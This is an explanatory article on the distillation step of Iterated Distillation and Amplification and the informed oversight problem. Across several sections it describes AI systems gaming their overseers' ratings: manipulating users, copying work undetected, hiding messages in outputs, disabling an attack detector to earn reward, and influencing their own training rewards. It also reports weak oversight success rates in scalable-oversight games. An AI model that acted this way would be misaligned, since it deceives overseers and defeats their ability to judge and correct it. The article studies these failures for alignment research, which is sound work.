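# The Distill Step in Paul Christiano's Iterated Distillation and Amplification

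## What the distill step does and where it came from

Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) is a proposal for training AI systems that exceed human ability while still serving the people who use them. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, developed it in a series of posts and papers from 2016 onwards. The method alternates between two steps. In amplification, a person works on a task with the help of many copies of a machine-learning model. This group (the overseer) is slower but more capable than the person or the model alone. In distillation, a fast model (the student) learns to do directly what the overseer did, and copies of the student assist the person in the next round.

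The proposal responds to a tradeoff in how people train models. Suppose a developer wants a good personal assistant. The developer can have the model copy an expert assistant, or rate each of its actions by how reasonable it looks. This keeps the model within the range of known human behaviour, which lowers the risk of harmful surprises without removing it, but also limits the model to near human ability. Alternatively, the developer can reward the model for how satisfied the client eventually is and let it find its own way there. This removes the limit, but nobody can write down everything the client cares about, so the model optimises a flawed proxy. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of user-reported satisfaction, which is a fair proxy for long-term benefit until a system maximises it. The system may then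 keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. IDA takes the first approach and tries to raise the limit by improving what the model copies.

### One round of the loop

Ajeya Cotra's 2018 summary of the scheme illustrates one round with the personal assistant example. A human expert, H, first trains a model, A[0], by imitation until it can read instructions, write emails and schedule meetings about as well as H can. (The example assumes much stronger imitation learning than existed in 2018.) A[0] has no skill that H lacks, but it runs faster than H and can run in many copies at once, so H delegates tasks to several copies. One looks for the best time for the client's recurring team meetings, another works out what to order for lunch, and a third balances the client's budget. H reads the results and combines them into better decisions than H could have reached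 alone in the same time.

This group, written Amplify(H, A[0]), takes far more resources to run than a single copy of A[0]. The distill step trains a new model, A[1], to reproduce the group's results quickly. H then works with copies of A[1], and together they oversee the training of A[2].

In pseudocode the whole procedure is one repeated line. Start with a randomly initialised model A, then keep applying

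A ← Distill(Amplify(H, A)).

Amplify takes a person and a model and returns the interactive process in which the person calls on the model many times. Distill takes an overseer and returns a model trained with "narrow" and robust techniques on a task the overseer already knows how to perform. Narrow techniques, such as imitation, stay close to the overseer's own judgments. Both functions are defined by what a technique has to achieve, which leaves the choice of technique open.

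An example from Christiano's early writing shows what the student takes over from the overseer. Someone asks whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water, and the model does not know. The overseer asks the model how one measures solubility, then how much salt dissolves in a litre of water (360 grams), then how much sugar does (2 kilograms), and concludes that sugar is about six times more soluble. In the version that Christiano and his co-authors built in 2018, the student trains on the original question and the final answer, without the intermediate questions. The student may learn to answer in a different way, for instance by heuristics that treat the problem as a whole. Either way, it now answers in one step what used to take three questions and a human judgment, and the overseer can use those questions for something harder.

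The purpose of the distill step is to limit the human work and computation needed for each answer. Suppose the person always consults two copies of the model, each student copies its overseer perfectly, and the starting model contributes nothing. Let s(n) be the number of people whose combined work the student imitates after n rounds. Then s(0) = 0 and s(n+1) = 1 + 2s(n), since each new overseer is one person plus two copies of the last student, so s(n) = 2ⁿ − 1. The student stands in for 1,023 people after ten rounds and more than a million after twenty, but each overseer's answer still requires only one person and two calls to a model. Christiano and colleagues similarly describe the agent they hope to produce as one that approximates an exponentially large team of copies of the human.

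The scheme does not rely on perfect copying, which is an idealisation. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, a guide to Christiano's ideas that he endorsed as reasonable, describes each round as two steps forward and one step back. The new student should be stronger than the previous student but much weaker than the overseer that trained it. Ability therefore grows only while amplification adds more than distillation loses.

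### Starting from a random model

Cotra's example begins with a model close to human level, while the pseudocode begins with random weights. The two are compatible because the human, H, can ignore useless help. An untrained model's replies to subquestions are usually incoherent, so H answers whatever H can unaided. Amplify(H, A) is then just H, and the first distill step is ordinary learning from a human expert.

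According to Christiano and colleagues, the student first learns the simple answers that the person can give alone. Once it supplies those reliably, the person can break slightly harder questions into simple pieces and give slightly better answers, which the student then learns. At every stage the overseer is modestly ahead of the student, which "chases this moving target".

Many readers nonetheless thought the near-human A[0] was part of the proposal. In a comment on Dai's *List of resolved confusions about IDA* (2019), one of them corrected this, writing that after the first distillation the student will be superhuman in some respects and subhuman in others, and not "basically human" in any sense. There is reason to expect such unevenness, because a neural network's skills depend on its architecture and training data, which need not favour the skills that evolution favoured in people. Social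 reasoning, for example, could lag badly if the training data contained no more of it than of anything else.

The supply of demonstrations also limits the first round. People have proved Fermat's last theorem, but nobody can provide ten thousand worked examples that hard. A developer could provide ten thousand exam questions with answers. The first student would then solve exam questions instantly but be unable to prove Fermat's last theorem, and the next round would have to use problems that a capable person can break down into exam questions in an hour.

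Christiano's statements support the correction. In the 2018 paper, the first student copies only simple answers. In reply to a critic who doubted that anyone could build faithful imitations of people, he wrote that he expected the imitations to make many mistakes, and that he aimed to ensure that even a much less capable student would be safe. In the FAQ, the process likewise starts from a deliberately restricted system, such as a question-answerer with a limit on how long it may reflect. The near-human A[0] therefore only simplifies the example. However, a weaker first student leaves more for the later rounds to do, and nobody has worked out at which round the student would match people in every area. Whether it ever would depends on whether hard reasoning can be broken into pieces small enough to delegate, an assumption known as the factored cognition hypothesis.

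### From ALBA to Iterated Amplification

Christiano described the loop in February 2016 under the name ALBA, in a version that trained the student on rewards from the overseer. He compared the second step to knowledge distillation, an established technique that trains a small neural network on the outputs of one or more large ones until it performs nearly as well with much less computation. IDA also transfers a teacher's abilities to a student that needs less computation, but it rebuilds the teacher from the latest student in every round instead of keeping the teacher fixed, as ordinary knowledge distillation does.

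In October 2016 Christiano treated the first half of the loop as a separate problem, which he called capability amplification. (He had earlier used "bootstrapping" and "policy amplification", but dropped both as too broad.) The task is to use a policy A, meaning any mapping from inputs to outputs, to implement a better policy A⁺, which may use a huge amount of computation. This fixed the division of labour between the two steps, since amplification could be arbitrarily slow as long as a later training step recovered the speed.

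That later step became more than copying in "Benign model-free RL", a March 2017 post. Christiano calls a system "benign" if it is not trying to act against its users' interests, even if it is incompetent. Model-free reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by reward without giving it an explicit model of its surroundings. In *Iterated Amplification*, his selection of posts on the subject, Christiano presents this post as the general outline of the scheme, into which arbitrary algorithms for reward learning, amplification and robustness can be plugged. Reward learning and robustness both concern how the student trains.

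The name "iterated distillation and amplification" comes from Cotra's summary. Christiano's October 2018 paper with Shlegeris and Amodei shortened it to Iterated Amplification and trained the student simply to predict the overseer's answers. This is partly why accounts of IDA often present distillation as supervised learning. According to *List of resolved confusions about IDA*, however, Christiano and others working on the scheme in 2019 usually had reinforcement learning in mind.

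### The analogy with AlphaGo Zero

Most explanations of IDA now use a comparison with AlphaGo Zero that came after the 2017 outline and before Cotra's summary. On 18 October 2017 Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, announced a Go program from the AI company DeepMind that had learned without any human games. It started with random play, and after three days of playing against itself it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. The next day Christiano (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, called the program a proof of concept for his alignment strategy.

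AlphaGo Zero uses a neural network that produces, for any board position, a prior p, which is an initial estimate of how good each move is, and a value v, which estimates who will win. To choose a move, the program runs 1,600 steps of Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that explores possible continuations of the game, guided by p and v. The search picks a better move than p would alone. Training then adjusts p to predict the search's result and v to predict the game's winner. The next search starts from a better estimate and so picks a better move, which gives p a new target. The process settles when searching no longer changes the network's estimate of how good each move is.

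In IDA terms, the tree search is the amplify step because it calls the network many times to produce a judgment better than the network's own. Training p on the result is the distill step because it lets the network reach nearly the same judgment without the search. The Go result is good evidence that this kind of loop can go from random behaviour to superhuman skill, with each teacher built from the previous student.

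AlphaGo Zero is weaker evidence for IDA than it looks, because Go has rules that determine a winner. It belongs to a family of methods called expert iteration, in which a search algorithm acts as the expert and optimises an objective stated in advance. Christiano and colleagues say the key difference is that their method has no such objective. In IDA, a good answer is defined only by how the person splits up questions and combines the answers. OpenAI drew the same contrast when it announced the 2018 work, saying that iterated amplification builds up a training signal, while expert iteration reinforces one that already exists.

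A reader pressed the point in the comments on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, noting that in Go somebody eventually wins, which keeps p from drifting away from reality. The reader later withdrew part of the comment, having misunderstood what corresponds to the search tree in IDA (the breakdown of a task into subtasks), but the remark about winning doesn't depend on that part. Christiano agreed in reply that AlphaGo Zero is in a real sense "better-grounded" than iterated amplification in general, and more likely to be stable. He added that this was part of the motivation for the 2018 experiments.

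Another commenter asked whether IDA is also grounded, since every chain of questions ends with a person answering without a model's help. The reply was that it is grounded when people supply the training data, but not when the system runs on simulated judgments. A simulated game of Go still has a winner even if both sides move at random, but a simulated human judgment has no comparable check. The person's unaided answers anchor the easy questions. On harder ones, if the person accepts a wrong subanswer, the error can enter the final answer. The student can then learn the error and repeat it when helping the person in the next round.

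In a variation on the Go case, a network plays somewhat better the longer it runs, but only up to a limit. Someone trains a second network to jump straight to the state the first reaches after 100 iterations, runs the first network onward from there, and repeats both steps. Without wins and losses to learn from, this process can do no better than what the original network would eventually have settled on by itself, which may be poor Go. Christiano accepts the parallel and agrees that amplification works no better than letting the human think for arbitrarily long. He does not consider this a strong objection, because he expects people, even those who each have only a short time, to converge on good enough answers to the questions they face. AlphaGo Zero's results do not bear on that expectation, because it is about human reasoning.

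The amplifier does not carry over either. Christiano wrote in the same post that tree search in pursuit of a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment, and he hoped that milder ways of improving a policy, such as letting it think longer, would. His distill step also involves more than imitation. The FAQ lists as a common misconception the idea that the agenda consists of running an aligned assistant for longer, imitating the result and repeating, much as AlphaGo Zero improves its network. Imitation mainly gives each new student a starting point, and most of the assurance that the student is aligned has to come from rewards, inspection of its reasoning and training against rare failures.

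## How the fast model learns from the slow overseer

People working on IDA have used "distill" for two training methods. In imitative distillation, the student learns to give the answers the overseer would give. In approval-based distillation, the student gives its own answer, the overseer rates it, and reinforcement learning makes highly rated answers more likely. Cotra's summary and the 2018 paper mainly describe imitation, while ALBA used approval.

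An overseer that consults many copies of a model before each judgment is too slow to rate everything the student does. In ALBA, it rates only a small share of the student's actions, and the student must learn from those ratings how to behave in unrated cases too. Christiano calls this semi-supervised RL.

William Saunders, writing as William_S (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework*, set out what one training step looks like under approval. The student samples an answer X to a question Y. The overseer then answers a second question, namely how good X is as an answer to Y. If r(X) is this rating and p(X) is the probability that the student gives to X, training moves the student's parameters in the direction

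r(X) × ∇ log p(X).

Here ∇ log p(X) is the direction that raises the probability of X fastest, so a higher rating raises that probability more. This is REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method. Saunders's version of imitation had the overseer score many candidate answers and the student train on the best one. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah objected in the comments that this was still reinforcement learning, because the ratings determined the target. Shah suggested that, for imitation, the overseer would answer many questions itself and the student would train on the resulting question-answer pairs.

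Reinforcement learning usually involves working out which of many earlier actions led to a later reward, but here the reward arrives as soon as the student finishes its answer. Christiano accepted in the same discussion that one could call the problem "contextual bandits", a term for tasks with one choice and one immediate reward. He kept the name "reinforcement learning" partly because the student still has to produce its answer one word at a time.

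Saunders expected the student to learn faster by imitation when good human data is available, because it does not have to discover good answers by trial and error. He expected approval to work better when the demonstrations are poor or hard to reproduce exactly.

### When the student cannot copy its overseer

In Christiano's example of a demonstration that is hard to reproduce, the overseer stacks blocks quickly into a tower, which falls in 1% of trials. The student is clumsier, so its tower always falls if it stacks quickly, but it could succeed by going slowly. A student trained to imitate the overseer is likely to stack quickly and fail every time, because the overseer sometimes fails but never stacks slowly.

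A short calculation shows why. Suppose the student stacks slowly and succeeds with probability q, and stacks quickly and fails with probability 1 − q. The student and the overseer do the same thing only if both fail, which has probability 0.01 × (1 − q). This is largest when q = 0, so the best imitation by this measure fails in every trial. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano describes a similar robot and notes that other natural measures of similarity lead to the same result, including KL divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ) and how hard it is for an observer to tell the robot from the person.

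The problem matters for IDA because amplification is meant to make the overseer more capable than the student. Christiano has said that copying an amplified overseer was the main case he had in mind. Training on the overseer's approval avoids this particular failure, because an overseer that never stacks slowly can still rate a slow, successful attempt highly.

The overseer could also act in a way the student can copy. However, finding a method within the student's abilities may be much harder than doing the task, because the overseer would need to know the student's limits in detail. In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano proposes a game in which a third player finds those limits. Hugh, the human overseer, and Arthur, the student, both attempt a task, and a second AI system called Eva guesses which output came from whom. Hugh must always complete the task while trying to pass for Arthur,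 and Arthur only tries to pass for Hugh. In the blocks example, Eva would soon notice that the fast successes are Hugh's, so Hugh would slow down, and Arthur would then have a successful method it could imitate.

The game can teach Arthur only what is in the "intersection" of the two players' abilities. If Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, they share no way of moving. Eva must also be able to tell success from failure, and Hugh must be able to understand what gives him away, either by trial and error or because Eva explains her guesses. The advantage is that neither player optimises for any result in the outside world except through Hugh's own decisions about how to do the task. Christiano thought this made a carefully engineered catastrophe much less likely, but he also wrote that the idea faced many challenges and that it was unclear whether it could work.

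Christiano and Ought, a non-profit that ran experiments related to the scheme, later moved from imitation towards approval. Wei Dai, who compiled the list of resolved confusions, explained the change based on emails with some of the people involved. By Dai's account, Christiano saw a big problem with imitation when the overseer exceeds what the student's type of model can represent. The closest copy would then give good results only under a rather sophisticated definition of "close". Dai had suggested that the overseer simplify its behaviour as a teacher does for a child, making the lessons harder until the student stops learning well and then backing off, but he received no reply on this point. Saunders gave a more practical reason for the change, that approval makes experiments with human participants easier to run, though he still leaned towards using imitation wherever possible.

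Approval-based training repeatedly samples answers and reinforces those that score well, including any that score well only because the overseer made a mistake. Dai worried that a long enough training run would find such answers and teach the student to give them. Christiano replied that developers could keep the student close to an imitation of the overseer, or use a method like meeting halfway. He mainly argued that they would have to fix the overseer's mistakes anyway, because a competitive system needs to search through many actions for the highest-rated one, and the people inside the overseer also do some searching. Dai answered that the overseer's own searches are likely to be safer, because the overseer can decide for each situation how many options to consider and how to avoid dangerous ones, while the designer of a training run has to set such limits in advance for every situation.

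### The 2018 experiments

The 2018 experiments used imitation. Christiano and colleagues ran four processes in parallel:

1. An expert, H, answers a sample of questions with the student's help. H asks a subquestion, the student answers it, and after a fixed number of such exchanges H gives a final answer. The system stores the whole transcript.
2. A second model, H′ (the "human predictor"), trains on these transcripts to predict which subquestions H asks and which final answer H gives.
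3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with the student's help.
4. The student trains to predict these answers directly from the questions.

H′ is meant to save the expert's time. It only has to learn how to split questions and combine answers, which should take far fewer examples than learning to solve whole problems. It needs new transcripts throughout training because the student's replies to subquestions change as it improves.

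The researchers tested the method on five algorithmic tasks. In each one, the student reads a large set of facts, such as all the edges of a graph, and answers questions about it.

| Task | Question | How H splits it | Queries to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an element end up after k applications of a permutation? | Apply half of the steps, then the other half | 7,000 |
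| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined through other variables? | Evaluate the two variables in its definition and combine them | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What is the sum of a function over all strings that match a pattern? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the tree that contains a vertex? | Find a vertex on the way to the labelled one and ask about that | 20,000 |
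| Shortest path | How far apart are two vertices of a graph? | Find the first vertex on the path and measure from there | 24,000 |

Permutation powering shows how the student's ability grows. A permutation σ rearranges up to 64 elements, and σᵏ(x) is the place where element x ends up after k rearrangements. H can look up a single rearrangement. To find σ¹³(x), H asks the student for y = σ⁶(x) and then for z = σ⁶(y), and looks up σ(z).

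At first the student's answers about σ⁶ are useless, but H can work out σ² and σ³ from lookups alone, so the student learns those first. Once the student has learned σ³, H can answer σ⁶ by asking the student for σ³ twice. The student then learns the powers from 4 to 7, then those from 8 to 15, and eventually those up to 63. It learns to answer σ⁶³ without splitting the question, while a program that applied H's method recursively would need 63 lookups.

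On all five tasks, the student learned almost as quickly as an identical model trained on the correct answers. That comparison model needed tens of millions of labelled examples, while Iterated Amplification needed only the 6,000 to 24,000 queries to H in the table. The student still trained on a very large number of answers, but H′ and the student generated them, so the expert had far less work to do. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to require many more queries, since predicting a person's decisions might take a high-quality language model.

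Generating an answer also took about as much computation as training on it, which roughly doubled the computation per question. Each answer required between 3 and 10 calls to both H′ and the student, and the student trained on it about 10 times before the system discarded it.

The student was always less accurate than its overseer. The overseer was slightly less accurate on each new level of difficulty than the student was on the level below, because each of the overseer's answers depended on several subanswers. If two subanswers are each right 99% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right about 98% of the time. To keep training stable, the overseer used an average of the student's recent versions instead of the newest one.

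The experiments show that a student can learn from an overseer that keeps changing and depends on the student, without any correct answers for the full problems. They do not show that people can provide such training, because a hand-coded algorithm played the role of H. OpenAI explained that using a human would have introduced complications, and that the goal was to match ordinary supervised learning with less information. The researchers also chose the mix of questions so that every subquestion H might ask was reasonably likely to appear in training. A developer working on realistic tasks would have to construct such a mix.

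The tasks did not test the block-tower problem either. The same network could learn all five from correct answers, so the overseer never demonstrated anything the student could not learn. The experiments also did not test safety, because they measured accuracy on puzzles, which cannot show whether a student would act against its users' interests.

### What the overseer adds to the cost

Christiano's 2017 outline includes an estimate of how much more expensive this kind of training would be than ordinary reinforcement learning:

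extra cost = training slowdown + (overseer calls per student call × relative cost of the overseer).

The training slowdown covers the extra work of learning a reward function and making the student robust. As an example of values he would be happy with, Christiano gave

10% + 0.01% × 1000 = 20%.

In this example the overseer is a thousand times as expensive as the student, but developers call it only once for every 10,000 calls to the student. These figures are targets rather than measurements, and the result depends heavily on how often developers call the overseer. With one call in a hundred, the overhead would be 10% + 1% × 1000 = 1,010%, making training about eleven times as expensive. Approval-based distillation is therefore affordable only if the student can learn from very few ratings. One way to do this is to train a cheap model to predict the overseer's ratings and use its predictions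 as the reward. Christiano and colleagues expected many important applications to work this way.

The formula also leaves out the number of rounds. Training N separate students would take about N times as much training, which Christiano thought would make the scheme unworkable. Developers could start each student from the previous one's parameters, or train a single student continuously, as the 2018 experiments did. But a continuously trained student helps produce its own rewards and could learn to manipulate them. Christiano suggested sometimes having the person judge without the student's help, or consulting an older version of it.

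### Distillation in current practice

Developers now often train small "student" language models on the outputs of larger "teacher" models. *On-Policy Distillation* (Lu, 2025) describes a drawback of training the student only on text that the teacher wrote. If the student makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, it can end up in situations it has not seen in training, where it is likely to make another. Reinforcement learning avoids this by training the student on its own attempts, but a single score for a whole answer does not show where the answer went wrong.

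Lu, who works at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes a method that combines distillation with reinforcement learning. The student writes an answer, and a stronger model grades every token (a word or part of a word) in it. Lu compares this to a chess teacher grading each of a pupil's own moves. In the same analogy, ordinary distillation is like watching a grandmaster play, and reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach.

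In on-policy distillation, a stronger system judges what the student does, as in Christiano's scheme. But the teacher is a fixed model rather than one rebuilt from the improved student, and no human takes part in the grading. The block-tower problem also remains if the grades measure how likely the teacher was to choose each token, because a teacher that never stacks slowly would give slow stacking a low grade.

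*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, June 2026) restores the loop. A strong model answers a question, and a weaker model criticises the answer. The teacher is the strong model given the criticism, and the student is the same model without it. The student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each token of the original answer. In the next epoch, the updated model writes new answers and the weaker model criticises them. In IDA terms, the criticism amplifies the model, and training distills the improvement back into it.

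Distillation raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score on IFEval, a test of how well models follow instructions, from 61.6% to 68.7%. The original model reached 72.1% without any training when it could read a criticism and revise its answer. Distillation therefore kept about two thirds of the gain from criticism, although the comparison is rough because the critic used in training had itself received extra training. A smaller model improved from 38.2% to 42.7% on difficult science questions. That result is weaker evidence because the test had only 121 questions and 42.7% was the best score among ten checkpoints, the last of which scored 39.3%.

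Like the person in IDA, the weak critic guides a system that knows more than it does. However, Jin and colleagues train only on criticisms that lead to a correct revised answer and pass a relevance check. This requires a way to recognise correct answers, whereas Christiano designed IDA for tasks where nobody has one.

The company Deep Cogito uses the name IDA for its own training method. Its *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) introduced five models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. In the company's version of amplification, the model spends more computation on a problem, using techniques similar to step-by-step reasoning, checking answers or sampling several responses. Distillation then trains the model to reach the better result without the extra computation. The method repeats these two steps, as Christiano's does, and builds each teacher from the latest student.

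Later that year, Deep Cogito's *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) extended the method to a model with 671 billion parameters, training its reasoning process as well as its final answer. The company reports that this model matched a version of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, with 60% shorter reasoning, and that all eight Cogito models together cost less than $3.5 million. If distillation had moved some of the work into the model's parameters, we would expect shorter reasoning. But Deep Cogito did not publish a comparison with the same models trained without the loop, so the base models or the training data may account for some of the results.

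Deep Cogito calls IDA an alignment strategy, but the published tests measure ability. The company counts human data among its costs, yet it describes amplification as using only a model and more computation. It applies its method to all domains, including those without an automatic way to check answers, and does not explain what replaces Christiano's human expert in deciding what a good answer is.

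## Whether the overseer can judge what the student knows

ALBA, Christiano's 2016 version of the scheme, came with an argument that a student trained on its overseer's ratings would be aligned. The argument, known as the Oversight Lemma, has four steps:

1. The overseer is aligned and more capable than the student, so it makes the best available estimate of how good an action is.
2. The student is weaker, so it cannot expect to beat that estimate.
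3. From the student's point of view, maximising the rating is therefore the same as maximising goodness.
4. A student that maximises its rating does what is best as far as it can tell, so it is aligned.

The second step can fail. Let U(a) be how good an action a really is and r(a) the overseer's rating of it. The lemma still holds if r(a) contains errors, but only if the student cannot predict them. Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, calls such a rating an "efficient estimate" of U relative to the student. Even an overseer with greater general ability than the student may not produce one, because the student has evidence about its own action that the overseer may lack, namely the computation that produced it. Informed oversight is the problem of giving the overseer enough of that evidence to judge the action correctly.

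Training makes the gap worse because it favours whichever action gets the highest rating. Suppose the overseer misses a serious flaw in one action out of a hundred, and rates these flawed actions slightly higher than sound ones. The overseer then judges 99% of randomly chosen actions correctly. But if the student picks the highest-rated of 300 independent candidates, it will pick a flawed one about 95% of the time, because the chance that at least one candidate has a missed flaw is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰.

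### Copied pictures and random strings

In Christiano's main example, someone asks the student for an original picture, and the student copies an existing one with a few changes. The student needs only one picture to do this, but to rule out copying, the overseer has to check the result against every picture the student might have used, which could be millions. Even an overseer who is a far better artist than the student may miss the copy and reward it as highly as original work.

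Some forms of imitation have the same problem. A developer can train a second network, a discriminator, to tell the student's pictures from the overseer's, and reward the student for fooling it. The discriminator also has to recognise a copy without knowing which picture to compare it with. Christiano thought this was even harder to fix than the problem with ratings. An overseer can look at how the student made a picture, but a discriminator can't, because seeing the student's internal state would reveal who made it.

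The student can know far more about its output than the overseer can check, as a puzzle about strings shows. SHA-256 turns any input into a string of 256 bits, and it is a one-way function, meaning that it is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Suppose the overseer wants a string that does *not* come from an input made of 111 followed by 100 more bits. The student can choose a string at random, with only about a 1 in 2¹⁵⁶ chance of breaking the rule. But it could also pick an input of that form and output the result. The student would know that this string breaks the rule, while the overseer might have to try 2¹⁰⁰ inputs to find out. Because the overseer can't feasibly do that, it has to give both strings the same rating.

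Arbital gives a more practical version, in which the overseer wants cat pictures without hidden messages. The overseer cannot find a well-hidden message, so it cannot reward the student for leaving one out.

If the overseer wanted a string that *does* come from such an input, the student could reveal the input, and the overseer could check it with one computation. Similarly, a student that fills in part of a Sudoku grid can show the full solution to prove that its part is right. A comment on the Arbital entry points out that in the hidden-message case, there may be a proof that a message is hidden, but there is no such short proof that none is. Realistic tasks involve arguments both for and against an action, so the overseer needs a way to get the arguments against it from a student that benefits from withholding them.

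### Proposed remedies

One remedy is a much smarter overseer. This could work for the pictures, where the search is long but feasible, though no overseer could make 2¹⁰⁰ attempts. The remedy also fits IDA badly, because each overseer is meant to be only modestly ahead of its student. The student may have learned patterns from a huge amount of data, while the overseer judges each action from a fixed state of knowledge. Wei Dai suggested giving the overseer access to the same data. Christiano replied that this made the problem less obviously hopeless, but that nothing guaranteed the overseer would use the data as effectively as the student had.

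Another remedy is to show the overseer the student's internal computation. Some networks have an attention mechanism, which selects the parts of the input to draw on. If the student used one to draw on a particular painting, the overseer can look at that painting and make one comparison instead of searching. This is harder if the student has memorised the painting in its weights. Christiano hoped that transparency would also protect the overseer from manipulation, since an overseer that sees how an action exploits its biases can allow for them. A language model's written reasoning gives a partial view of its computation, but rewarding reasoning that looks acceptable can teach the model to leave out what the overseer would dislike.

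The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, still pursues this remedy. Its plan includes an optional tool, mechanistic anomaly detection, which ARC describes as a way to tell whether outputs look good "for the right reasons". A copied picture looks good for the wrong reason, so such a tool should flag it. ARC says the plan would work if its ingredients turn out as hoped.

The student could also explain its own actions, for example by pointing out similarities between its picture and the ones it trained on. Christiano noted in 2016 that an honest explanation can lower the student's rating. In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, Saunders discusses a version that rewards the student for the overseer's rating plus a measure of how informative the explanation is. The student then tends to withhold damaging explanations, or to choose actions because they are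 easy to explain rather than because they are good.

A numerical example shows why changing the size of the bonus does not help. Suppose the overseer rates an original picture 0.9. It also rates a copy 0.9 if it does not notice the copying, but 0.2 if the student admits to it. Admitting adds a bonus b, which an original picture does not get because there is nothing to admit. The student will admit to copying only if 0.2 + b is more than 0.9, so b must be above 0.7. But then admitted copying scores higher than an original picture, so the bonus rewards copying.

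Saunders proposes letting the overseer accumulate information over time. The overseer could then use what it learns from one explanation to help judge later actions that come without one.

OpenAI has tried rewarding the explanation separately. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes a method in which the model first answers the user and then produces a second output, the confession, in which it admits any undesirable behaviour. The confession's score depends only on its honesty, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils ‘Confessions’ Method to Make AI Models Honest*. ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* reports that in 25% of cases, GPT-5 carried out a task and then trained on its report of whether it had followed OpenAI's safety policy, instead of on the task itself.

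This removes the penalty for honesty only while the confession has no effect on the reward for the answer. In the picture example, the copy would keep its rating of 0.9, so the developers would learn about the copying without reducing the incentive to copy. If they used the confession to lower the rating, honesty would be penalised again. They also need a way to tell whether a confession is honest, which is easier for a shortcut that appears in the record of the task than for a painting memorised in the weights.

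### Why not reject what the overseer cannot understand?

Dai did not see at first why informed oversight was an important problem, because it seemed to matter little whether art was original. He asked why the overseer could not simply give a low rating to any action whose rationale it did not understand. This would limit the student to the overseer's level, but later rounds of amplification would raise that level.

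Christiano answered that this would make the system uncompetitive. Suppose that some action X works well, but it is very hard to discover why. An overseer that insists on understanding the reason cannot allow X until it does. After several more rounds the overseer may understand X, but by then a more capable student could find an action Y that works for even more complicated reasons. The student would always have useful knowledge that it could not act on, while a rival developer's system could use everything it knew. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Christiano gave the example of an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with an inscrutable argument about physics. Rejecting every such design would permanently rule out a large range of things the AI could do.

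It is dangerous for the overseer to approve the action and judge it by its results instead. Christiano's later post on informed oversight explains why, using the example of an AI that defends a computer system. The overseer gives a high reward when nobody appears to have attacked the system. The AI searches for actions that lead to this reward, and one is to disable whatever would have revealed an attack. Watching everything the AI does may not help, because the overseer may be unable to interpret a sequence of bits crossing a network.

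This example confused Dai, who had assumed that the overseer would reward only actions whose good consequences it could foresee. Christiano explained that he was making two separate arguments. Rewarding only foreseeable benefits makes the system less competitive, and rewarding observed results instead makes it unsafe.

Earlier in the exchange, Dai had suggested that the overseer ask how much it would approve of the action if it had thought of the action itself. The overseer would sometimes approve something harmful, but it would also make such mistakes if it made the decisions itself. Christiano replied that an overseer that makes a sophisticated decision usually understands why it works, unless it guessed luckily or used a very powerful search. He considered powerful searches dangerous for the same reason.

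Dai was not fully convinced, because Christiano had also said that people often have to rely on what worked in the past. Someone with a faulty attack detector might try many defences, find one that happens to fool the detector, and keep using it. So the risk exists even without a student. Training probably increases it, since training can cover far more actions than a person would try, but that is a difference of degree. Developers can still follow Dai's rule if they are willing to accept a weaker system. Dai and Christiano disagree about how much weaker it would be, and neither offered an estimate.

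### What it would take to know everything the student knows

Dai also asked why the student now seemed to know more than the overseer, when in earlier descriptions distillation produced a less capable system. Christiano replied that solving informed oversight would make the overseer more capable in the sense that matters, by ensuring that it knows everything the student knows.

Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* gives a preliminary definition of this standard. Let E stand for our own expectations, E₁ for the overseer's and E₂ for the student's. The overseer "dominates" the student if, for any bounded quantity X and any suitably simple information Φ about E₁ and E₂,

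E[X | Φ] = E[E₁[X] | Φ].

We trust the overseer's estimate even when we also know the student's. If the overseer puts X at about 3 and the student puts it at about 7, our best guess is 3.

An overseer that knows whatever the student knows would repair the Oversight Lemma. If the student knows that its picture is a copy, for example, the overseer knows it too. Suppose the overseer's rating of each action is its honest estimate of U, and the student chooses a₁ over a₂ because a₁ has the higher rating. The overseer then expects a₁ to be better. We trust the overseer over the student, so we expect the same, and nothing the student believes about its own action should change our minds. The repair covers only the choices the student makes during training, not the student's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs.

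The standard is demanding because it covers even methods that nobody designed or explained. Suppose training searches through many programs and keeps one that predicts past data well. That success is a reason to trust the program on new cases, so the overseer has to know whatever the program's workings imply about those cases. In Christiano's easy case, the program reasons from rules such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying". An overseer with the training data can work out that the rule makes the past observations likely, conclude that it is probably true, and follow the same deductions. In a harder case, the program simulates a room atom by atom, and the overseer would have to translate facts about atoms into facts about the people in the room.

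To make this practical, Christiano considered letting the overseer inspect the student's computation, consult its training data or train jointly with it. He thought none of these would plausibly meet the standard without some additional mechanism.

### Tests of judges that know less

Recent experiments measure how well a judge can supervise a more capable system. Engels (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, modelled supervision as a game between an overseer and a stronger opponent, and gave both players Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. He also studied a nested process in which trusted models oversee a stronger model, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. With a gap of 400 Elo points in general ability, the estimated success rates were:

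| Game | Success rate of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia (a game of hidden roles) | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

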